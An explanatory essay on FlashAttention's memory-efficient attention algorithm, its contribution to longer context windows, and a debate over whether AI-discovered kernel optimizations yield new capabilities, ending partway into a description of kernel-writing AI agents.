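# Whether systems optimizations found by AI could unlock new AI abilities, as FlashAttention did

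## How FlashAttention made longer inputs practical

FlashAttention is a method for computing attention, the central operation of modern AI language models. It runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train and run those models. Researchers at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published the method in 2022. It produces the same output as ordinary attention, apart from rounding error, in less time and with far less memory. FlashAttention is a systems optimization, a change that makes a model run faster or in less memory without altering what it computes.

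In the two years after FlashAttention's release, the amount of text a language model could take in at once rose from a few thousand words to several hundred thousand. Models could then answer questions about a whole book or work across a large body of code. FlashAttention was one of the causes, though how much it contributed is debatable. The issue matters more now that AI systems search for such optimizations themselves. For example, *AVO* (2026) describes AI agents searching for optimizations, including to attention on recent Nvidia chips. Some forecasts of AI progress give little weight to pure efficiency gains, on the grounds that they make existing abilities cheaper but add no new ones. FlashAttention is the obvious test case for that claim.

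### Why attention is expensive

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context length is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Attention is the step in which each token in a transformer draws on information from the others.

For each token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant token B is to token A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A function called softmax then converts all of A's scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for A is the average of every token's value under those weights. If the queries, keys and values of N tokens form the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and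 each vector has d entries, the whole operation is:

S = QKᵀ/√d,  P = softmax(S),  O = PV

The table of scores, S, and the table of weights, P, each have a row and a column for every token. An input of N tokens therefore needs N² comparisons, each requiring about d multiplications. Doubling the input length quadruples both the arithmetic and the size of the tables. Each transformer layer also runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, and every head has its own tables.

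At 2 bytes per entry, one table for one head takes about 2 MB for 1K tokens (1,024), 0.5 GB for 16K and 34 GB for 128K. Nvidia's A100, the GPU used in most of the experiments below, has 40 or 80 GB of main memory. Measurements agree with these estimates. Rabe and Staats (2021), in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, ran a single attention head on one of Google's TPU chips. The standard method used 1 GB of extra memory at 16K tokens, roughly what S and P need together. At 64K tokens, where the two tables would take about 17 GB, it ran out of memory on a chip with 16 GB.

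Memory speed limits attention as well as memory size. A GPU has two main levels of memory. For the A100, *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) lists 40 to 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, and 192 KB of on-chip memory (SRAM) beside each of the chip's 108 processors, which moves around 19 terabytes per second. SRAM is thus about ten times faster than HBM but, even in total, some two thousand times smaller. Arithmetic on GPUs has sped up more than memory has, so the processors often sit idle while data arrives. The standard way of computing attention makes this worse, because the GPU writes S to HBM, reads it back to apply softmax, writes P to HBM, and reads that back to multiply it by V. Even at 1K tokens, each table is about ten times the size of one processor's SRAM, so it goes through HBM instead.

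### How the method works

FlashAttention never stores the full tables. It divides them into tiles small enough to fit in SRAM. For each tile, the GPU loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes the scores, applies softmax, multiplies by the values, adds the result to a running output in HBM, and discards the tile. A single kernel (a small program that runs one operation on a GPU) does all of this, so the intermediate numbers stay on the chip.

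The obstacle is softmax. Each weight depends on a total over the whole row of scores, and a tile holds only part of the row. Dao and colleagues get around this by carrying two numbers per row from tile to tile. One is m, the largest score so far. The other is ℓ, the sum so far of e raised to the power of each score minus m. Subtracting the maximum keeps the numbers in range: Rabe and Staats point out that, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of a score of 89 or more already overflows. When a new tile contributes its own maximum m′ and sum ℓ′, the update is:

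m_new = max(m, m′)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) · ℓ + e^(m′ − m_new) · ℓ′

The kernel rescales the partial output by the same factors before adding the new tile's share.

For example, a row with the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3 can be split into two tiles. The first tile gives m = 2 and ℓ = e⁻¹ + 1 ≈ 1.368. The second gives m′ = 4 and ℓ′ = 1 + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.368. The update yields m = 4 and ℓ = e⁻² × 1.368 + 1.368 ≈ 1.553. Processing the whole row at once gives e⁻³ + e⁻² + 1 + e⁻¹, which is also 1.553. Dao and colleagues prove by induction that the running output after the last tile exactly equals the output of standard attention.

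Training adds a backward pass, in which the GPU works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Standard attention keeps S and P in HBM for this pass. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the two numbers per row, and recomputes each tile on the chip when the backward pass needs it. Recomputation usually saves memory but takes longer. Here it also saves time, because the GPU can rebuild a tile in SRAM faster than it can fetch one from HBM. In a test by Dao and colleagues with 16 heads and 64 sequences of 1K tokens, the number of arithmetic operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but HBM traffic fell from 35.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the running time from 35.1 to 11.7 milliseconds.

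### Memory and speed improve in different ways

FlashAttention needs extra memory proportional to the input length N, where standard attention needs N², but it reduces time only by a constant factor. The arithmetic is still proportional to N²d. HBM traffic falls from the order of Nd + N² to the order of N²d²/M, where M is the SRAM size. This is a large reduction because d² is many times smaller than M for typical models, but traffic still grows with N². Dao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can asymptotically improve on this traffic across all SRAM sizes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, likewise describes FlashAttention as having linear memory, with quadratic arithmetic and traffic under a much smaller constant.

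The appendix benchmarks in the paper's longer version, *FlashAttention* (2022), show both patterns. They run one attention layer with 8 heads forward and backward on 16 sequences at a time, using a 40 GB A100. The standard method here is the one in PyTorch, a widely used programming library.

| Tokens | Memory, standard | Memory, FlashAttention | Time, standard | Time, FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
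| 1K | 1.2 GB | 0.2 GB | 3.7 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 2K | 4.4 GB | 0.4 GB | 13.2 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 4K | 17.0 GB | 0.8 GB | 50.4 ms | 30.1 ms |
| 8K | out of memory | 1.7 GB | – | 118.5 ms |
| 16K | out of memory | 3.3 GB | – | 470.5 ms |
| 64K | out of memory | 13.4 GB | – | 7,493 ms |

When the input length doubles, standard attention's memory use roughly quadruples, while FlashAttention's doubles. Running time quadruples for both. At 4K tokens, FlashAttention is about 1.7 times faster than standard attention without dropout and masking, two extra steps that many training runs include, and 3.3 times faster with them.

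A constant-factor speedup still allows longer sequences, but only in proportion to the speedup. When a fixed quantity of text is cut into sequences of N tokens, the attention arithmetic per sequence grows with N² while the number of sequences falls, so the total grows in line with N. A kernel that runs twice as fast can therefore handle sequences twice as long in the same time. Dao's *FlashAttention-2*, a July 2023 post on the second version, described the gain as a 16K context for the former price of 8K. The change in memory growth allowed a much larger increase in length. In the table, the standard method uses 17 GB for 4K tokens, while FlashAttention uses 13.4 GB for 64K.

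The later versions of FlashAttention improved only speed, since the step from quadratic to linear memory could be made only once. According to *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), versions 2 to 4 sought to keep the arithmetic units busy within each tile, first by dividing the work better and then by overlapping steps on newer Nvidia chips. This raised utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a kernel achieves.

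### What the 2022 experiments found

Some of the original experiments held the input length fixed and measured speed. Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large, an older language model, on eight A100s with inputs of 512 tokens. With FlashAttention, it reached the target accuracy in an average of 17.4 minutes over ten runs, compared with 20.0 minutes for the Nvidia code that held the record in MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark. This is the 15% improvement usually quoted, and it is modest given that the spread around each average was about a minute and a half. They also trained two sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with 1K tokens of context. The smaller took 2.7 days with FlashAttention and 9.5 days with the popular HuggingFace code, while the larger took 6.9 days and 21.0 days. The headline "3x" figure comes from this comparison. Against Megatron-LM, a better optimized framework from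 Nvidia, the gain was 1.7 times. Model quality was essentially the same in every case, as expected, because FlashAttention performs the same computation.

Other experiments used the savings to train on longer inputs. With 4K tokens of context, GPT-2 small trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM at 1K (4.7 days), and its perplexity fell from 18.2 to 17.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. (The table in the conference version of the paper gives 17.2, but the text still gives an improvement of 0.7.) For long documents, the team increased the input length of RoBERTa, another older model, from 512 tokens. Its score on labelling hospital discharge summaries rose by 4.3 points at 16K tokens. Its score on matching cases at the European Court of Human Rights to the articles at issue rose by 8.5 points at 8K tokens, then fell slightly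 at 16K. The reported gain of 6.4 points is the average of 4.3 and 8.5.

The claim to "entirely new capabilities" is based on two artificial tasks, Path-X and Path-256. A model sees a black-and-white image one pixel at a time and must decide whether a path connects two points. Path-X images have 128 × 128 pixels, or about 16K tokens, and Path-256 images have 256 × 256, or about 64K. Earlier transformers had either run out of memory on these tasks or scored no better than chance. A transformer with FlashAttention reached 61.4% on Path-X, where guessing would give about 50%. To get this result, the team first trained the model on smaller images, then gained about 4 points from a final round of extra training.

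The transformer that scored 63.1% on Path-256 used block-sparse FlashAttention, a variant that skips most of the tiles according to a fixed pattern. The exact version did no better than chance. Memory cannot explain the difference, since both versions need about 13.4 GB at 64K tokens in the benchmarks above. Speed is a more likely explanation, because one forward and backward pass at that length, with dropout and masking, took 9.3 seconds for the exact kernel and 0.06 seconds for the block-sparse one. Skipping tiles changes what the model computes, so the block-sparse variant is an approximation and does not meet the definition of a systems optimization. Only the Path-X result counts as a new ability that came from running the same computation more efficiently.

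### Whether it crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a limit on cost, memory or delay beyond which a model can't practically be trained or used for a task. In a lecture, *Optimizing Attention for Modern Hardware*, Dao (2026) says that increasing the context length "slows down (or stops) training". An optimization saves money if training was only slow, but it lets developers do something new if training had stopped altogether.

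Path-X is a borderline case of FlashAttention making a new ability possible. The task needs 16K tokens, and standard attention ran out of memory on the benchmark GPU at 8K. But the benchmark used 16 sequences at a time. With a single sequence, standard attention would fit 16K tokens into about 17 GB per layer. A model in training keeps its attention tables for every layer, so six such layers would need more than 100 GB, which is more than any A100 has. Engineers could still have split the model across several GPUs, or recomputed the tables layer by layer and accepted a slower run. FlashAttention made training a 16K transformer routine instead of awkward and expensive, and there is no clear line between that and making it possible.

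Rabe and Staats posted an exact attention method with low memory use in December 2021, five months before FlashAttention. They postponed the division in softmax until the end of each row, so a program needs only running sums of the weighted values and the weights, plus a running maximum to prevent overflow. Their own program handled a sequence of about one million tokens, with one attention head, on a single TPU chip in 45 seconds. After their first draft, they learned that a 2019 paper had described the same rearrangement, under the name "lazy softmax", without discussing its effect on memory. They concluded that the research community had overlooked the trick.

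At 4K to 16K tokens, Rabe and Staats's program ran 8 to 13% slower than standard attention in ordinary use, and 30 to 35% slower when it also computed the gradients for training. Dao and colleagues explain that Rabe and Staats aimed to reduce total memory use, whereas FlashAttention is designed to reduce reads and writes to HBM, which determine running time on a GPU. FlashAttention also updates a single copy of the output as it goes, while the earlier program held one partial output per block until the end. Rabe and Staats suggest that they saw no speedup because TPUs already have a good balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

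The move from quadratic to linear memory, which looks like the change that would make previously infeasible input lengths possible, was already public when FlashAttention appeared. FlashAttention added a constant-factor speedup of roughly 2 to 4 times on GPUs, which seems to have mattered a good deal in practice. Before FlashAttention, developers had to accept slower training to save memory, but now the memory-saving method was also the fastest, so they had little reason not to use it.

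### How much of long context it explains

Dao claims fairly modest credit for FlashAttention. In the 2024 post announcing *FlashAttention-3*, Dao writes that the method "contributed to" the growth in context length from 2K–4K tokens in GPT-3 and OPT to 128K in GPT-4 and 1M in Llama 3, and that most libraries for training and running transformers now use it. In an earlier post, *FlashAttention* (January 2023, with the same main title as the paper), Dao calls the method "just a step" towards long context.

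That earlier post contains the best direct evidence for the claim. At the time, 2K tokens was the standard limit. With Megatron-LM, going from 2K to 8K tokens cut the useful work per GPU by a factor of 1.9. With an improved FlashAttention, it fell by only 7%. The improvement was needed because the first version split the work by sequence and by head. Large models training on long inputs have few of either on each GPU, so many of its 108 processors had no work. Dao also trained two models at both lengths, and the longer context improved predictions in both. Perplexity fell from 5.45 to 5.24 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 5.02 to 4.87 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

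The timing is also consistent with FlashAttention having helped make longer inputs practical. Anthropic's Claude reached 100K tokens in May 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reached 128K that November. But several other obstacles to longer inputs were overcome in the same months, and there is good evidence that faster attention alone would not have been enough.

The clearest evidence concerns how transformers represent the order of tokens. Attention alone ignores word order, so a model must encode each token's position in its vectors, and models handle positions beyond their training range badly. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta's LLaMA models, which accepted 2,048 tokens. They used FlashAttention in all of their training. When they only continued training on longer inputs, the effective context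 grew from 2,048 to just 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 batches. They then scaled down the position numbers so that the positions of a 32K input fell within the range used in the original training. After 1,000 training steps, the models could use 32K tokens. *YaRN* (2023), a later paper on extending context, puts this extra training at a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude less than the original training. The models had fast attention throughout the experiment but could use 32K tokens only after the position encoding changed.

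Training data made a similar difference. Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, extended a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model by training it on 80K-token sequences. In their main test, the model had to recite a sentence hidden at different places in a document of up to 128K tokens. It scored 88.0, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 87.1, while other open models built for long context scored between 18.0 and 70.0. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to data. They used up to 5 billion tokens, drew more heavily on long documents within each type of source, and kept the overall mixture of sources unchanged. They believe the model had already acquired most of the ability to use distant information during its original training on short inputs, and that a small amount of the right data brought it out.

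The same work also shows FlashAttention's contribution, since Fu and colleagues relied on its second version. They ran the project on eight A100s in about five days, which is within reach of a university laboratory. Training at 80K tokens was only about three times slower than at 4K, although the inputs were twenty times longer, because most of the time went to moving data between memories and between chips, and the attention arithmetic added little to it. Although FlashAttention's memory use grows only linearly with input length, their setup ran out of memory beyond 80K, with stored keys and values taking up most of the space. Chen and colleagues met the same limit at 32K, and used up to 128 GPUs mainly for their memory.

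Better chips also account for some of the progress. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and its successor, the H100, reaches 989 trillion. When Dao ran the same FlashAttention-2 code on an H100, without using any of the chip's new features, the speed rose from 230 to as much as 335 trillion operations per second.

FlashAttention may also have indirectly helped keep developers on exact attention, though this effect is harder to measure. Before 2022, many researchers expected long inputs to require approximate attention, which reduces the arithmetic by ignoring or compressing part of the table. ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* explains that these methods reduced accuracy and ran inefficiently on real hardware, and that large models still rely on exact attention. In the 2022 benchmarks, exact FlashAttention was faster than the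 approximate methods up to somewhere between 512 and 1K tokens. Beyond that, the best approximate methods were faster, and at 4K tokens one called Linformer was more than four times faster. Developers still stayed with exact attention, presumably because its computing demands had become tolerable and they did not doubt its quality.

Attention remains expensive. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the bottleneck for long-context applications, and *FlashAttention-3* (2024) expressed only a hope that faster attention would "unlock new applications in long-context tasks". Without FlashAttention, developers could probably still have built models with 100K tokens of context by combining the method of Rabe and Staats with better position encodings and data, but they would have paid perhaps two to four times as much for the attention step. Some frontier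 companies could have afforded that. The five-day university project of Fu and colleagues would have been much harder to justify, as would the many cheap experiments that showed researchers what else long context required.

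## Two views: new abilities, or the same abilities for less

FlashAttention saved time and memory, and developers used much of the savings to handle longer inputs. AI systems now search for similar speedups. On the unlocking view, these speedups will lead to models with new abilities, while on the savings view they will mostly make existing abilities cheaper. Few authors have addressed this exact question, so each view here combines several people's writing on related questions, such as what drives AI progress and how far AI can automate research. No single author holds every premise of either view, and some hold premises of both.

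### Why speedups might lead to new abilities

The unlocking view depends on what developers do with the money they save. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), gives a clear account of this. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a more formal one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, provide the link to FlashAttention and to automated search. Their claims combine into this argument:

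1. Amodei holds that models trained with more compute do steadily better on a wide range of tasks.
2. Pilz and colleagues add that steady progress can have sudden results. A model's prediction error falls smoothly, but the problems it can solve may change abruptly.
3. Amodei treats a way of running a model more efficiently on its hardware as equivalent to having more compute.
4. Amodei also holds that developers spend these savings on training smarter models, because smarter models are worth so much.
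5. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be "especially potent" at finding improvements that help at every scale of training, a group in which they include FlashAttention.

If all five are true, speedups found by AI should lead to new abilities, though none of these authors draws that conclusion about kernels.

Amodei illustrates the argument with invented numbers. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. An improvement equivalent to doubling the compute cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. A developer who still spends $10 million gets a model that solves about 46%, if progress between those points is smooth. A gain of six points is hardly a new ability, but the effects of successive improvements multiply. Amodei says that AI companies often find improvements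 equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. Ten improvements of 1.2 times are equivalent to about 6 times the compute, which would add about 16 points on the same scale.

Pilz and colleagues show that the two views describe two effects of the same improvement. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, hardware converts the money into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance p:

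p = f_a(f_h(i))

When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. The savings view stresses the access effect, and the unlocking view stresses the performance effect. FlashAttention improves f_h because it lets the same chip complete more operations per dollar. It seems to have had both effects, since it helped a university group as well as large companies train on longer inputs.

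The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so making them more efficient can do little except cut costs. Also, Amodei's claim is about training, whereas some of the savings from running models have gone to customers. By his account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price.

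### Measuring what FlashAttention contributed

Sanderson and colleagues try to quantify individual improvements. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps small training runs about as much as large ones, and compute-dependent if it helps large runs but does little for small ones or even makes them worse. The three improvements they class as compute-independent are FlashAttention, layer normalization (which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable), and rotary embeddings, or RoPE (which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors). Their compute-dependent group includes the transformer and mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks.

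Their measure is compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more training compute developers would need to get the same result without the innovation. If C_b is the compute of the baseline model, and C_e that of an equally good but more efficient one, then:

CEG = C_b / C_e, where C ∝ active parameters per step × training steps

To test their classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, compared with roughly 600,000 for full training. They counted the steps each modified model needed to match the baseline's final error. A model that matched it in half the steps had a CEG of 2. For the few that never matched it, they compared how many steps the baseline and the modified model each took to reach the modified model's best error.

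| Change | CEG, 50M parameters | CEG, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| RoPE | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The combined gain of "up to 3.5×" comes from the smaller model; the gain in the larger model is 1.8×. FlashAttention contributed almost nothing to either figure. Multiplying the gains from layer normalization and RoPE alone gives 3.43 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, about what all three changes achieved together. Because FlashAttention computes the same function as ordinary attention, its gain of 1.06 presumably differs from 1 only because of random variation between runs. Sanderson and colleagues accept that its CEG is 1 under their definition.

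The formula counts parameters and steps, and FlashAttention changes neither, so the result is 1. An exact count of operations would put it slightly below 1, since FlashAttention recomputes tiles during the backward pass. FlashAttention did cut running time, from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger, a speedup of 1.3 to 1.5 times. Sanderson and colleagues kept each model's design fixed, so no run used the spare time or memory for longer inputs, where FlashAttention had made the most difference.

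The 3.5 figure is therefore evidence about layer normalization and RoPE, which both change what a model computes, and doesn't support the unlocking view's claim about systems optimizations. A measure based on time or money could capture FlashAttention's gains, and the choice of measure may matter a lot. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, cites two estimates of how much more efficiently developers can now train a model to the level of GPT-2. One is a 707-fold reduction in running time on fixed hardware, including gains from FlashAttention and lower-precision arithmetic, and the other is a reduction of about 75-fold in cost. Both estimates imply similar yearly gains per operation, which suggests that much of the difference between them comes from faster execution.

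### Why speedups might only cut costs

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes the most direct case for the savings view in two essays for the newsletter Interconnects. The wider argument also draws on a study of past progress by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*:

1. Lambert expects AI to become extremely good at optimizing narrow, measurable targets, including the efficiency of GPU code.
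2. Lambert also holds that new categories of AI require paradigm shifts, which this kind of optimization probably won't produce.
3. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most measured progress in training algorithms to two large changes, and little of it to the many small ones.
4. Sanderson and colleagues agree that the largest gains tend to come from compute-dependent changes.
5. Lambert expects better infrastructure to raise the pace of experiments by a fixed amount, after which other limits take over.

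#### Hill climbing and paradigm shifts

Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects in March 2026, predicted that AI would make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", which means improving something in small steps and keeping each change that helps. But Lambert gives three reasons to expect diminishing returns. First, agents do well on a single metric, but the best researchers balance many, and a lower test error doesn't always make a model more useful. Second, each extra agent adds less, because agents come up with similar ideas and need people to direct them. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. One researcher might usefully direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Third, people still decide who gets the computing budget, although Lambert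 considers this a minor obstacle.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman at programming large GPU systems within a few years and that experiments will become far easier, but that this will not make models "dramatically different in nature".

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs, provides some evidence. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR rated how original the idea behind each record was, and ideas it rated shallow or moderate accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One record came from switching to a newly released PyTorch attention library, which gave a 30% speedup. AI agents shared credit for four records,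 none of which METR rated as deep. But these four resembled recent human records, and they are too few to show that agents are less original.

The speedrun supports Lambert's description of what AI is good at, but it can't show whether hill climbing leads to new abilities. Its rules fix the model's quality, so the only possible result is the same ability for less.

A supporter of the unlocking view could reply that paradigm shifts also depend on cheap compute. The research group Epoch AI notes that training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Whoever had the idea first would have needed enough compute to see it work. FlashAttention was an incremental improvement in how a known function is computed, and it still helped make long inputs practical.

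This reply is persuasive about abilities such as reading a whole book at once, but weaker against Lambert's actual claim, which is about advances such as continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its training ends. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how new an ability must be to count. Long context was a large practical change within the existing paradigm, and Lambert's argument is compatible with more changes like it.

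#### Where past progress came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured the loss in efficiency. Most of the improvements increased efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and all of them together by a factor of less than 10.

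They then tested whether some improvements are worth more in larger runs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters alongside LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. For each design, they fitted a curve relating error L to training compute C:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated lowest error any model could reach, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute. The ratio therefore grows about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in C. The measurements fit this pattern, since the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach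 a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The other large change was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of it into model size. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas, without new training runs, to calculate a 3.7-fold gain from that correction. Everything else they counted gave a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. They compared the gains as logarithms because gains multiply, and the two large changes made up 88% of the total.

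Much of this result is extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of interest, and Epoch AI describes the step to that scale as "heroically extrapolating". Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at a measured point, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two large changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so their share is more reliable than the total.

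Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites studies in which mixture-of-experts also becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, so reclassifying it would make the share of scale-dependent changes even larger. Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, neither new architectures nor faster kernels were the main cause.

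Supporters of the unlocking view can answer Gundlach and colleagues in two ways. First, the 88% is a share of a total that excludes systems optimizations by definition. Gundlach and colleagues say that FlashAttention reduces time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it adds nothing to that total. Second, their finding makes compute more important. If much apparent algorithmic progress came from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, then a kernel that gives developers more operations for their money contributes to progress in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that scale-dependent designs can look unimpressive in small tests, so cheaper large experiments should help researchers discover them.

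The second answer is correct in principle, but the effect is modest in size.

 

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, doubling the speed of an entire training run is equivalent to about six months of ordinary growth in compute.

#### The largest leaps

Sanderson and colleagues call FlashAttention a critical advance, but they write that compute-dependent breakthroughs "often represent the most significant leaps in capability". From published results, they estimate a CEG of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts, and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. Their estimates are about 1.7 times each for RoPE and layer normalization, and 1 for FlashAttention. These estimates weaken the fifth premise of the unlocking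 view. Automated search should be best at finding compute-independent improvements because researchers can test them in small models with little compute, but these improvements tend to be less valuable.

The ranking is somewhat unfair to FlashAttention because Sanderson and colleagues don't measure every advance the same way. They base their estimate for sparse attention on running times, and their upper figure for mixture-of-experts on GPU-hours. On that basis, FlashAttention would score 2 to 4 times, the practical speedup they report for it. That is more than RoPE or layer normalization, though still not close to the transformer. Their own experiments also give little support to the ranking. Sparse attention and multi-query attention (in which all heads share one set of keys and values) did worse than the baseline at both model sizes, though they came close to it in the larger model.

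### Where the views part

The two views agree that AI will find more speedups and that developers will use them. They disagree on four points:

1. Whether AI finds new designs or only tunes known ones. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 of human labor. Preliminary runs with AI agents, after more than $10,000 of spending, reached "expenditure horizons" of only $0 to $3,000 on METR's scale for comparing agents with human effort. That suggests agents were then poor value even at tuning, but the runs were preliminary and stronger models have since appeared. The line between design and tuning is also blurred, since FlashAttention combined a known rearrangement with careful engineering.

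2. How much speed is left. No kernel can exceed its chip's peak speed, and Amdahl's law limits what a faster kernel does for a whole training run. Sanderson and colleagues put FlashAttention's speedup at 2 to 4 times over standard attention, but saw total training time improve by at most 1.5 times. If only small gains remain, the savings view is right however skilled AI becomes at finding them.

3. Whether any threshold lies within reach of that speed. On a smooth curve like Amodei's, doubling the compute makes a model slightly better at everything. It adds a new ability only if some task is just out of reach, and Pilz and colleagues say that such jumps are hard to predict. A faster kernel alone can't repeat FlashAttention's step to linear memory.

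4. Whether efficiency feeds back into faster research. Lambert accepts that better infrastructure speeds up experiments, but expects a one-time gain. On the unlocking view, each speedup also makes the search for the next one cheaper, and may help researchers find the new designs that Lambert thinks optimization can't supply. Growth models of AI takeoff depend on whether these returns shrink faster than they accumulate.

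## What AI systems have found in attention and other kernels

Kernels are a good place to test whether AI finds new designs or only tunes known ones, because several teams have published what their systems changed and how fast the results run. By late 2026, AI systems could match or beat expert code on most of the kernels these teams tested. They usually won by a few percent on kernels that experts had already spent months on, and sometimes by a factor of two or more on the rest.

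*ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural changes to a kernel from local ones. A structural change alters how the kernel divides work among the chip's threads, where it keeps data, or how it overlaps data transfers with arithmetic. A local change adjusts instructions, waiting points or memory allowances without changing the overall arrangement. FlashAttention's structural change was rare because it altered how memory use grows with input length. Most structural changes only make a kernel faster by some fixed factor.

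### How a kernel agent works

A kernel agent is an AI system that writes, tests, times and rewrites kernels in a loop. It starts from a definition of the operation, the input sizes that matter and the chip that will run it. Each round has five steps:

1. A language model writes a new kernel or edits an earlier one.
2. A compiler translates the code into GPU instructions. If this fails, the model reads the error message and tries to fix the code.
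3. A test program runs the kernel and compares its output with a trusted result, allowing for small rounding differences.
4. If the output is correct, the test program times the kernel over many runs.
5. The system keeps the kernel if it is fast enough and otherwise discards it. The model studies the timings, and often data on where the chip sat idle, before it tries again.

Kernels suit this method because a computer can score every attempt without human judgment. The systems differ mainly in how much they let the model decide. In earlier systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure picks past programs to show the model, and the model writes the next one. The agent in *AVO* decides what to read, what to change and when to test.

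Other systems give the model more help with planning. *K-Search* (Cao, Mao et al., 2026) has the model keep a tree of possible optimizations, each with a priority score. The system makes several attempts to code an idea before giving up on it, so that a single coding mistake doesn't rule out a good idea. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) introduces a programming language in which the agent must state which threads do which job, so the compiler can identify a faulty step before the kernel runs. In three runs each on a data-clustering kernel, with the same budget of 80 million tokens, the median best kernel ran at 1.14 times the speed of a tuned baseline for agents using this language and 0.93 times for agents writing ordinary GPU code.

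### Seven days on attention

*AVO* is the most direct test of an AI system against FlashAttention. Nvidia researchers asked a general-purpose coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to speed up attention on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chip. The agent had programming guides, chip documentation and the source code of existing kernels, including FlashAttention-4. It worked for seven days without human help, tried more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. A supervising process redirected it when it stalled or went in circles.

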